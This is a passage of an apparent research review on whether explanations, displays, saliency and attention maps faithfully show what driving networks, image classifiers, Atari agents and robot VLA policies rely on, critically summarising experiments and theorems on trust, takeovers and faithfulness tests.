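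If a wrong explanation can lower confidence in a car that drives well, a plausible one might raise confidence in a car that drives badly. Kaufman and colleagues did not test this second case, which is the one that matters for unwarranted trust, and they excluded three drives because the car had sped, crossed the centre line or failed to yield properly. The effect may not be symmetrical, since an obvious error could lower people's confidence more than a sensible explanation raises it. The study also had no group without explanations, so it is unclear whether the correct ones raised confidence at all.

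### Plausible explanations of bad driving

*Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles* (2025), a small experiment with 34 people, tested explanations shown during bad driving. Participants watched 20-second videos of real Teslas in Full Self-Driving mode. In four of the videos, the car made a mistake, such as turning left into oncoming traffic or speeding up suddenly in a bumpy car park. Some videos showed only a map of the surroundings and the current manoeuvre, while others added a written and spoken explanation. Participants then rated whether the car had behaved appropriately, from −2 to +2.

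The average rating for the mistakes was −0.14 without explanations and 0.56 with them. This shift from mild disapproval to mild approval is in the worrying direction, but the paper reports no significance test for it. The only significant effect of explanations on approval (p = 0.04) covers all eight videos, half of which showed acceptable driving.

The design also makes the result hard to interpret. Explanations apparently accompanied only some of the videos, so the comparison may partly be between different driving mistakes. People were much more forgiving of a car that took a wrong turn than of one that overtook into oncoming traffic. Swapping the explanations between videos for half of the participants would have fixed this. There is also reason to be cautious about the numbers, because one reported average is −2.06 on a scale whose lowest value is −2.

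### Vague and specific explanations

In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) asked whether passengers are better off not hearing about a car's perception errors. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride the spoken explanations were vague. Pedestrians were called "road users", bicycles and vans were both called "vehicles", and a traffic light was called a "traffic sign", without giving its colour. On the other two rides the explanations were specific, but some contained a mistake, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had mistakes in 1 of 22 explanations, and the other in 12 of 24.

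| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Anxiety | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Wish to take over | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The ride with specific explanations and many errors made participants significantly more anxious than either of the other rides. Participants could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and they pressed it about five times on that ride, compared with about twice on the others. They also wanted to take over significantly more than on the ride with vague explanations, but not significantly more than on the ride with specific explanations and few errors, so this may have been partly because they heard so much detail.

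The vague explanations hid the car's mistakes, as intended. A car that misidentified half the objects it saw would have given the same explanations as one that misidentified none. Passengers would be equally calm in both, so their trust would not depend on how good the perception system was. A specific explanation at least gives them a chance to notice the mistakes.

Omeiza and colleagues call this a paradox because the more open explanation made passengers feel worse without making them safer. The errors never affected the driving, and passengers could not take over anyway, so their anxiety had no benefit. The same anxiety might be useful to a Level 2 driver or a remote operator, and Omeiza and colleagues suggest that operators and developers should know about such errors. The experiment can't show whether anxious passengers would have caught an error that mattered, because it included no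 such errors.

### Showing what the car detects and plans

Many car interfaces use graphics instead of sentences. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested an overlay that colours the parts of the scene the car has recognized, such as pedestrians and other vehicles. The tests used a simulation with 32 people and a video of real driving with 41. The overlay improved situation awareness (noticing what is in the scene, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next), and mental load stayed low.

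*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of information in an online study with 216 people: the car's detections, its predictions of what other road users will do, and its own planned maneuvers. People liked the predictions least. When people disliked a display, they also judged the car to be less capable, similar to what Kaufman and colleagues found with sentences. The results also showed signs of overtrust in automated vehicles generally.

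*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, summarizes the two earlier studies in more detail. The overlay of recognized objects did not change trust. Showing the car's planned path raised trust, and showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load.

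In the 2026 paper's own experiment, an algorithm adjusted a windshield display to maximize trust, perceived safety and acceptance, and to minimize mental load. It adjusted up to 16 settings, such as the size and transparency of the planned path, and used people's ratings of each version to propose the next one. The 74 participants took part on three consecutive days. After the first day, the display either kept adapting or stayed as it was. One group had no display at all.

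Among people whose display kept adapting, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, and mental load fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale. They reported more trust than people with a frozen display, but the gap did not grow significantly from day to day, so part of it may have been there from the start.

The adaptation changed only the overlays, not the car, so the rise in trust is hard to count as an improvement. The algorithm had no information about how much trust the car deserved, and it would have searched for the settings that people trusted most even if the car had been worse. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure takeovers and that the optimized displays could change how closely people monitor the car.

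Sometimes the goal is for drivers to monitor the car less. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) had 30 drivers search for letters on a touchscreen while a simulated car drove along a highway. Spoken messages about stopped vehicles ahead increased the drivers' trust and improved their performance on the touchscreen task. This is a benefit if the car announces every obstacle. But *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that people who trust automation more tend to watch the road less. They are then less likely to see an obstacle that the car has missed.

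### Takeovers

Drivers' behavior when the car needs help is better evidence than ratings. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a dataset from a simulator study of Level 3 driving, compares a basic display with an explanatory one. The 64 drivers went through planned and unplanned takeovers.

Drivers with explanations did not take over significantly faster in either kind of takeover, but they steered more smoothly. Their steering angle varied 58% less, and their sideways speed varied 46% less. They also reported trusting the car more and feeling safer before, during and after the takeover, by at least 1.4 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal curve, the average driver with explanations trusted the car more than about 92% of drivers without them.

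The dataset's description suggests that the explanations may have helped by calibrating trust. The results don't favor this over the simpler interpretation that the explanations raised trust regardless of how reliable the car was. Distinguishing between the two would have required testing a less reliable car as well. The smoother steering is an improvement, but it comes after someone has realized that the car needs help.

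Displays of uncertainty may work differently, because they show the driver when to be suspicious. Colley and colleagues (2026) describe two older experiments. In one, by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who saw bars showing the car's uncertainty trusted the car less, but this was not a failure, since they also took control sooner. In the other, by Beller and colleagues, a simple face-like symbol for uncertainty increased both awareness and trust.

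### Silent failures

In a silent failure, the car misses a hazard, or plans a path that conflicts with it, and gives no warning, so the driver has to discover the problem alone. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied silent failures with 48 drivers in a motion simulator. Its focus on these failures makes it the experiment most relevant to supervising a controller. Each driver faced six of them in a simulated Level 2 car. The hazard was in plain view in three and initially hidden in the other three, as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle.

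A quarter of the drivers had no special display. Another quarter saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third group saw the planned path as a green line on the road, and the rest saw both. In each failure, the box around the hazard was missing, or the green line ran straight through the hazard, or both. A driver who checked the display against the road could therefore see what was wrong, at least after the hazard became visible.

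Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. The type of display had no statistically significant direct effect on whether they took over. Boxes raised the awareness that drivers reported afterwards by 0.6 points on a 7-point scale but did not significantly change their reported trust. Showing the planned path raised reported trust by 16 points and the combination raised it by 21, on a scale where the average rating was 46. Earlier studies of displays also found that showing recognized objects improved awareness and showing the planned path improved trust.

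Wang and colleagues then used a statistical model to split each display's effect on takeovers into the effect through awareness and the effect through everything else. All three displays had a significant positive effect through awareness, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays increased takeover success in this way. But a pedestrian's safety depends on the sum of the two effects. In the table, only the relative size of the numbers is meaningful, and a positive number means more successful takeovers than with no display.

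| | Through awareness | Everything else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | about 0 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

For the planned path, the two parts cancel out, so the best estimate is that drivers who saw it were no better at taking over from the car, though they trusted it considerably more. The results don't show that trust caused the negative part, because that part's uncertainty range includes zero and the final model of takeover success doesn't include trust as a predictor. The boxes look more promising because they improved awareness without clearly raising trust, and their two parts have the largest sum.

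Even the effect through awareness is open to doubt, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over in time. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian may well report having been more aware than a driver who has just hit one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect. With 12 drivers and about 55 recorded events per display, the difference in success rate between two displays has a standard error of at least 7 percentage points, so a display could have raised or lowered success by 10 points without producing a significant result. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windshield did improve takeovers in silent failures.

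Darkness had a much larger effect than any display. At night the odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower than in daylight. Drivers also trusted the car less at night and were more likely to tense their muscles in preparation. Less trust, then, doesn't guarantee better error detection if the driver can't see the hazard. (Wang and colleagues write in their discussion that awareness was higher at night, but their results show that it was lower.)

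The kind of failure may also matter. Li, Gao and colleagues tested explanations in a simulator while attackers fooled the car (*Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*). In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the type of attack.

### Designed displays and a network's own heat map

These experiments all showed people sentences, boxes, lines or colours that a designer had chosen, rather than a heat map from a driving network. Often no driving network was involved. In the silent-failure study, experimenters drove the simulated car by hand and drew the overlays on a recording of the drive. Omeiza and colleagues inserted the perception errors while editing the explanations.

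This matters because a missing box can reveal a missed detection, and a heat map has no equivalent. A box means the car has detected an object there, so a pedestrian without one is a sign of trouble. On a heat map with colours scaled like those of DriveSTA's maps, some region is warm even when the network has missed everything important, and a pedestrian in a cold region may still have been detected through another input.

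The planned path is also different, because it is the controller's output rather than an explanation of that output. A driver can compare it with the road and see if it runs through a pedestrian, which isn't possible with a heat map. If drivers gain trust but no clear benefit from a display they can check this easily, there is little reason to expect more benefit from a heat map.

If a separate object detector draws the boxes in a real car, they resemble the object-detector placebo described earlier. A box around a pedestrian does not prove that the planner used the detection.

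The findings about trust probably apply to heat maps better than the findings about awareness do. People in these studies gained or lost trust in response to sentences and graphics without knowing how faithful the explanations were. Awareness improved most clearly when the display marked individual objects, which heat maps do less well because they show blurry patches of colour.

The experimental conditions also make drivers look more capable than they would be on the road. The longest experiment lasted three days, and most gave each person less than an hour with the system. Drivers in the silent-failure study had practised on one failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive, so they had good reason to stay alert. The 85% success rate is probably optimistic, because a real Level 2 driver might go months without a failure and because crashes in the simulator hurt nobody.

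A direct test would compare two groups of drivers during silent failures, one that sees the network's real attention map and one that sees only the road. If 85% of drivers handle a failure successfully without the map, detecting a drop to 75% would take about 250 failures per group. With six failures per driver, each group would need 40 to 50 drivers. To keep the failures surprising, however, each driver should meet only one, so the simulator experiment would need about 500 drivers in total.

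## Tests of saliency and attention maps on classifiers and game agents

An experiment with drivers could show whether a heat map changes how they react, but not whether the map is faithful to the network. Trust based on an unfaithful map is warranted only by luck. Researchers can test faithfulness without viewers by changing the network, its input or the world that the input depicts, and checking whether the map and the output change as they should. The tests described here used image classifiers, networks that process text, and agents that play Atari games.

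### Scrambling the network

A map that explains a trained network should change when what the network learned is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of an ImageNet classifier with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. After each step, they made a new map for the same picture and measured how similar it was to the original map.

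Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so those methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when the network could no longer recognize anything. This method computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives much crisper pictures than plain gradients. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

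After several steps of scrambling, the Integrated Gradients map of a bird still looked like the bird, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the label, had become unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. A viewer who sees only brightness would miss that change. The bird's shape persists because Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the picture and a blank baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero whatever the network does, so a white digit on a black background will show up in any network's map. This may be part of why testers in the dog-breed experiment rated the flawed classifier no lower than the sound one when they saw Integrated Gradients maps.

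In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures. The networks memorized the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients maps from these networks still highlighted the digit in the picture, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps of a working classifier.

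Some of these maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that involves no training. The researchers worked out why for a network with a single layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. The pattern of active units changes at edges but not within uniform areas, so edges appear in the map and uniform areas are flat. This happens even with random weights. Pedestrians, cars and lane markings all have strong edges, so a map that mostly traced edges would highlight the same things an engineer hopes a driving policy is using.

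### What later work corrected

Two later papers showed that a method can fail the scrambling test without being flawed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributed such failures to the test images. If a digit is the only object in an image, a map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of an untrained network may reasonably do so too. The two maps will then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the network.

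Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right map was known and differed from what an untrained network would produce. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Plain gradients passed too. Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example maps instead of measuring it, but the examples are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation maps do depend on the network in some tasks. They also concluded that the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

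Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with the test. First, it favors noisy maps. Two maps of random dots don't resemble each other, so a method that produced random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass. Second, scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones working. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the scrambling. The test counts that similarity against the map.

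They compared the results with a test that blurs the regions a map ranks highest and records how far the network's score falls. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test, although it had ranked below both in the scrambling test. Their argument about lower layers doesn't cover the last step of the original test, in which every layer was random and Guided Backpropagation maps still looked the same. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation might cover that step.

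Researchers now claim less for the scrambling test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only to complement other tests. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues its maps did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Showing that a map changes when the controller's weights are randomized rules out little more than a map that ignores the controller.

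### Is attention an explanation?

A separate dispute over attention maps began with networks that classify text. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

To check the first expectation, they ranked each text's words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much removing the word changed the output. For film reviews, the rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and removal. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.65. This fits the earlier concern that layers before the attention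 step blend information between positions.

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted the word "waste" and the substitute highlighted "was", and the network gave the same score with both. There were exceptions, such as hospital notes about patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such notes are enough to determine the answer.

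Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument based on substitute attention weights. An optimizer had constructed those weights separately for each text, and no network had produced them, so they don't show that a network could reach the same predictions while attending to other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that an explanation can be true even if another one exists.

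They proposed several tests of their own, the first of which checked whether the network needs attention at all. On two sets of news texts, a network forced to give every word equal weight did almost as well as one with learned weights (on one set, 0.960 against 0.964 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1). Shuffling the weights is therefore bound to be harmless on these texts, and there is nothing for an attention map to explain. They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights varied a great deal for notes about patients without diabetes, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there were less impressive than they seemed.

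Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original network's predictions while attending to different words. They found such "adversaries" for all four remaining sets of texts, with no loss of accuracy, though the adversaries' attention weights could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's substitutes did. Finally, they imposed the weights from each source on a much simpler network, which sees each word without its context.

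| Weights imposed on the simple network | F1, diabetes notes | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as support for attention as a form of explanation, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness. If a doctor underlined the important words in the notes, that would also help the simple network, without showing what the original network had used.

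The last row is more worrying for anyone who relies on attention maps. On film reviews, the adversary in this test was as accurate as the original network, yet the simple network did much worse with the adversary's attention weights than with equal weights. A network can evidently predict well while its attention map highlights unhelpful words. Nobody trains a driving policy to do this on purpose, but good driving doesn't rule it out.

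How easily an adversary can be trained to match another model's predictions with different attention weights depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports an attempt to train such adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it did not produce different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had suggested that a single yes-or-no score constrains the weights unusually little. A planned path consists of many numbers and may constrain them more, but that is a guess, which a developer would have to test by training an adversary.

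Attention could be partly faithful and still useless for catching errors if it looks the same when the network fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found this in a language model told not to use a certain word. In the hard cases, where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model went on to use the word and 1.2% when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These figures, like DriveSTA's maps, are averages that could hide a single unit that behaved differently, but someone looking at the averaged map would have had no warning of the failure.

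### The impossibility theorems

All these tests concern particular methods, and a better method might avoid their faults. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large and popular family of methods can't be relied on for some of the questions people ask of them. A feature attribution method gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its contribution to the output. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

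- A *complete* method gives numbers that add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for some baseline, such as a black image.
- A *linear* method treats features separately when the network does. If the output is just a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of other features. Both properties sound desirable, and people often choose these methods because of them.

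In a made-up example of how completeness can mislead, three policies each compute a braking score from a single number, a pedestrian's closeness, which runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1. The pedestrian is now at 0.8.

| | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Policy C | 0 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 |

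With only one feature, completeness means the attribution must equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0, which is 2 for every policy. But as the pedestrian comes closer, policy A doesn't react, policy B brakes harder, and policy C brakes less. An engineer who sees only the attribution cannot tell which policy is in the car. The gradient at 0.8 would distinguish them because it is 0 for A, 2.5 for B and −2.5 for C.

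Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this isn't a peculiarity of simple examples. Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide which of two behaviours a model shows near the current input, for example whether it responds to a feature or ignores it. Then

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

Sens (sensitivity) is the probability of detecting the behaviour, and Spec (specificity) is the probability of correctly reporting its absence, each taken for the model where that is hardest. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which exactly meets the formula's limit, so the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. In the example of the hundred clips, the guaranteed hit rate is never above the worst false-alarm rate.

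The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest, as a black image usually does. Second, for any behaviour near the current input, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models, which these methods describe correctly, do not.

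The theorem covers the worst case over all such models, and the methods may work better on the one network a developer has trained. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight data sets, with ten trained networks for each. They tested whether each method could show if the output would rise or fall with a feature, and if it was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image test treated single pixels as features, and a method might do better on patches the size of a pedestrian.

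The theorem doesn't apply to attention maps or the blurring maps described earlier, because they are not complete in this sense. That doesn't make them safer, because nobody has proved a guarantee for them either.

Testing the network directly, by changing a feature many times and recording the output, does come with a guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the output cannot change too abruptly. At 50 runs per second, that takes under seven minutes. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the engineer still has to know which feature to test.

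### Changing the game instead of the picture

A video game draws each frame from its game state, a record of where everything is. Saliency methods change the frame after the game has drawn it. Breakout never shows a ball partly blurred into the background, so the agent never saw one in training, and its reaction to the blur may be a poor guide to how it would play if the ball were elsewhere. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) instead changed the game state and let the game draw the new frame.

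The same distinction holds for driving. Blurring a pedestrian in a camera image leaves the shadow on the road and the brake lights of the car ahead, whereas removing the pedestrian in a simulator also removes the shadow and possibly the reason the other car is braking. Removal can therefore change too much to isolate the pedestrian's effect. Atrey and colleagues warn about interventions that alter more than intended, such as moving a player, which also changes its distance to every enemy.

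Researchers trained agents to play two Atari games in a version that let them edit the game state. Each experiment began with an explanation that a viewer might draw from saliency maps. The researchers tested it using gradient maps, blurring maps, and maps made by erasing one object at a time.

Players of Breakout can score heavily by knocking a tunnel through the wall of bricks, so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps of an agent playing the game highlighted the tunnel, which could mean that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The saliency at the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.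 The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

This refutes the story but doesn't show that the map was unfaithful. An agent that had learned to use tunnels only on the right would produce much the same maps, and they would be correct. The experiment measured brightness, not whether the agent aimed at the tunnel, so it can't distinguish an unfaithful map from a correct map of such an agent. The mistake was to generalize from one map to all tunnels. An engineer would make the same mistake by seeing one pedestrian highlighted on a map and concluding that the controller responds to all pedestrians.

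Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player. Because the game is predictable, the agent might have been using the score to track its place in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play.

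Every change made the agent play worse, some more than others, usually because the agent died early. But the brightness of the score on the maps varied over time in nearly the same way as in normal play. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency for the maps made by erasing objects.

| Displayed score | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | < 0.001 |
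| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | < 0.001 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 | < 0.001 |

All of these correlations except the one for the fixed score are significant by the p-values Atrey and colleagues report, although they write that only one is. But the correlations are weak, and the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Successive steps of one game are not independent, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Part of the correlation may also come from the method, which set saliency to zero once an agent had died.

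The maps correctly highlighted the score as important to the agent. A human player would hardly need the score, but changing it harmed the agent's performance. However, the score was about as bright when the agent was playing badly as when it was playing well, so the maps didn't show when the agent was in trouble, which is what someone supervising a controller needs to know.

In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be brighter on saliency maps than distant ones, which suggested that the agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured the relation between distance and brightness over 1,000 frames. On maps made by erasing objects, it was very weak and differed in direction among the five enemies. They then moved the enemies closer or farther away and found almost no effect on brightness, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04, none significant.

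The blurring maps better illustrate why the second step matters. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant effect, and it was small (−0.13). In ordinary play, distance changes together with many other things, such as the stage of the game, and any of these could have produced the original pattern. The tests that moved enemies had fewer observations for some of them, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the maps from ordinary play could have convinced a viewer that the agent watched nearby enemies, which these tests mostly did not support.

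### Using maps to find something to test

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps for exploring what an agent might be doing, as long as an experiment follows. Only 3 of the 46 published claims they surveyed that were based on such maps came with an experiment or other direct evidence, but those three are examples of how this approach can work.

In a study by Annasamy and Sycara, visualizations of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorized positions instead of learning to look for pellets. The researchers added an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent seemed to habitually shoot from the far left, which worked against the usual triangle of ships. When they turned the triangle around, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

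Rupprecht and colleagues studied an agent that plays a submarine game in which the player must surface for air. They generated screens that the agent rated highly for each action, and found low oxygen levels in the screens for every action, not only those for going up. This suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface when it was running out of oxygen. They then let it play and confirmed that it mostly died of suffocation, not collisions.

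*Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article by Hilton and colleagues, went further by predicting failures. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They combined attribution with an analysis of what the network's units detect, such as particular kinds of obstacle. They then edited the weights to blind the agent to one kind of obstacle without changing the rest of its behaviour. As they had predicted, the edited agent failed more often at that obstacle. An engineer couldn't make this prediction from a plain heat map, which doesn't show what the network has detected in the bright region.

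In all of these cases the evidence came from the experiment, and the picture only helped somebody think of it. It is hard to tell how much the pictures helped, because the examples are successes that researchers chose to publish. They don't show how many ideas drawn from maps turn out to be wrong, as all three of Atrey and colleagues' stories did to some degree. Watching the agent play might also have led to the same ideas, except in the case of the Breakout agent with the hint pixels, whose flaw was invisible in ordinary play.

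More recent work on game agents uses saliency maps more systematically. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most experiments on saliency maps still use Atari games, and it refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how an agent's saliency maps change over the course of training. It measures every frame, which avoids the temptation to pick only the most convincing ones. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

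A match with human gaze does not replace an intervention test. The same paper describes earlier work in which agents' blurring maps gradually came to resemble where human players look, and closer resemblance went along with better play. The resemblance is evidence that the maps look sensible to people, not that they are faithful to the agent. A program trained to predict human gaze would match it even better without using any information from the agent.

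## Attention maps in robot and driving policies

The networks in those tests either labelled an input or picked one of a few game moves. Many newer robots, and some driving systems, run on vision-language-action (VLA) models. These much larger networks turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the moka pot on the stove", into motion. Developers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it further on recorded demonstrations.

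Most of the experiments described here used π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its image encoder turns each patch of a camera picture into a vector, or token. A language model combines the image tokens with tokens for the words of the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, attends to the combined tokens and produces a short sequence of movements. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a version with three cameras, one on the robot's wrist. This version outputs 16 movements at a time for seven joints and the gripper. The arm carries out the first eight in 0.4 seconds, and then the model processes new images.

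Such a model has attention weights in every layer, and each layer contains several parallel attention units, called heads, each with its own weights. A picture labelled only "attention" could come from any layer or head, and could show attention from different parts of the input or output. Zhang, Xu and colleagues averaged over the heads in the last layer of the image encoder. The encoder never receives the instruction, so their map of a given scene would be the same whether the robot had to open a drawer or close a jar. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) maps attention from the action tokens to the image patches, which is probably closer to what most viewers assume they are seeing. Other researchers map attention from the word that names an object, or use a single head.

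### Cutting the connection that the map shows

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the actions depend on the connection shown in their maps. In every layer, they blocked the action tokens from attending to either the image or the text. The image and text tokens could still exchange information before the model began generating actions. With attention blocked this way, simulated robots attempted four sets of tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives the average success rate.

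| | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| Actions can't attend to the image | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| Actions can't attend to the text | 83.1% | 0.0% |

The connection from image to action is essential to π0.5, so a map of it at least shows something that matters. OpenVLA, an older VLA model, still completed almost a quarter of the tasks without that connection. Visual information must have reached its actions through the text tokens, which had absorbed it in earlier steps. A map of attention from actions to image patches omits that route.

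The two models also show that a sensible-looking map is weak evidence of competence. On the longest tasks, OpenVLA's most-attended patch lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5. OpenVLA's maps would probably look more convincing, but OpenVLA completed 58% of those tasks and π0.5 completed 93.5%. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that focused attention hurts performance.

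### Blurring the scene and measuring the movement

Blocking all attention to the image shows that the image matters, but not which part of it. To find that out, Zhang, Xu and colleagues devised the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). It resembles the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues but blurs many patches at once:

1. Run the policy on the sharp image V and record its action a*.
2. Make N = 100 random masks. Each divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and keeps each cell sharp with probability p = 0.3.
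3. For each mask m_k, mix the sharp image with a blurred copy: V_k = V ⊙ m_k + V_blur ⊙ (1 − m_k).
4. Run the policy on V_k and record the squared change in the action: δ_k = ‖π(V_k) − a*‖².
5. Give each patch the average change over the masks that blurred it:

S = Σ δ_k (1 − m_k) / (N(1 − p))

(The paper's formula treats p as the chance of keeping a cell, though the paper elsewhere calls it the masking ratio.)

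ISS fixes two weaknesses of the earlier method. Some of its masks hide several objects at once, so two pedestrians can both show up even if either alone would make the policy brake. Its score is also based on the action itself, so changes that don't affect the movement no longer count. But squaring the change in action still discards its direction.

Patches that have no effect also get a score. Suppose only the patch containing a jar lid matters, and blurring it always produces a change of 1. The lid then scores 1. A patch of bare wall scores about 0.7, because 70% of the masks that blur the wall also blur the lid. The ranking, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues rely on, is still correct. But on a map whose colour scale starts at zero, the wall would look 70% as influential as the lid.

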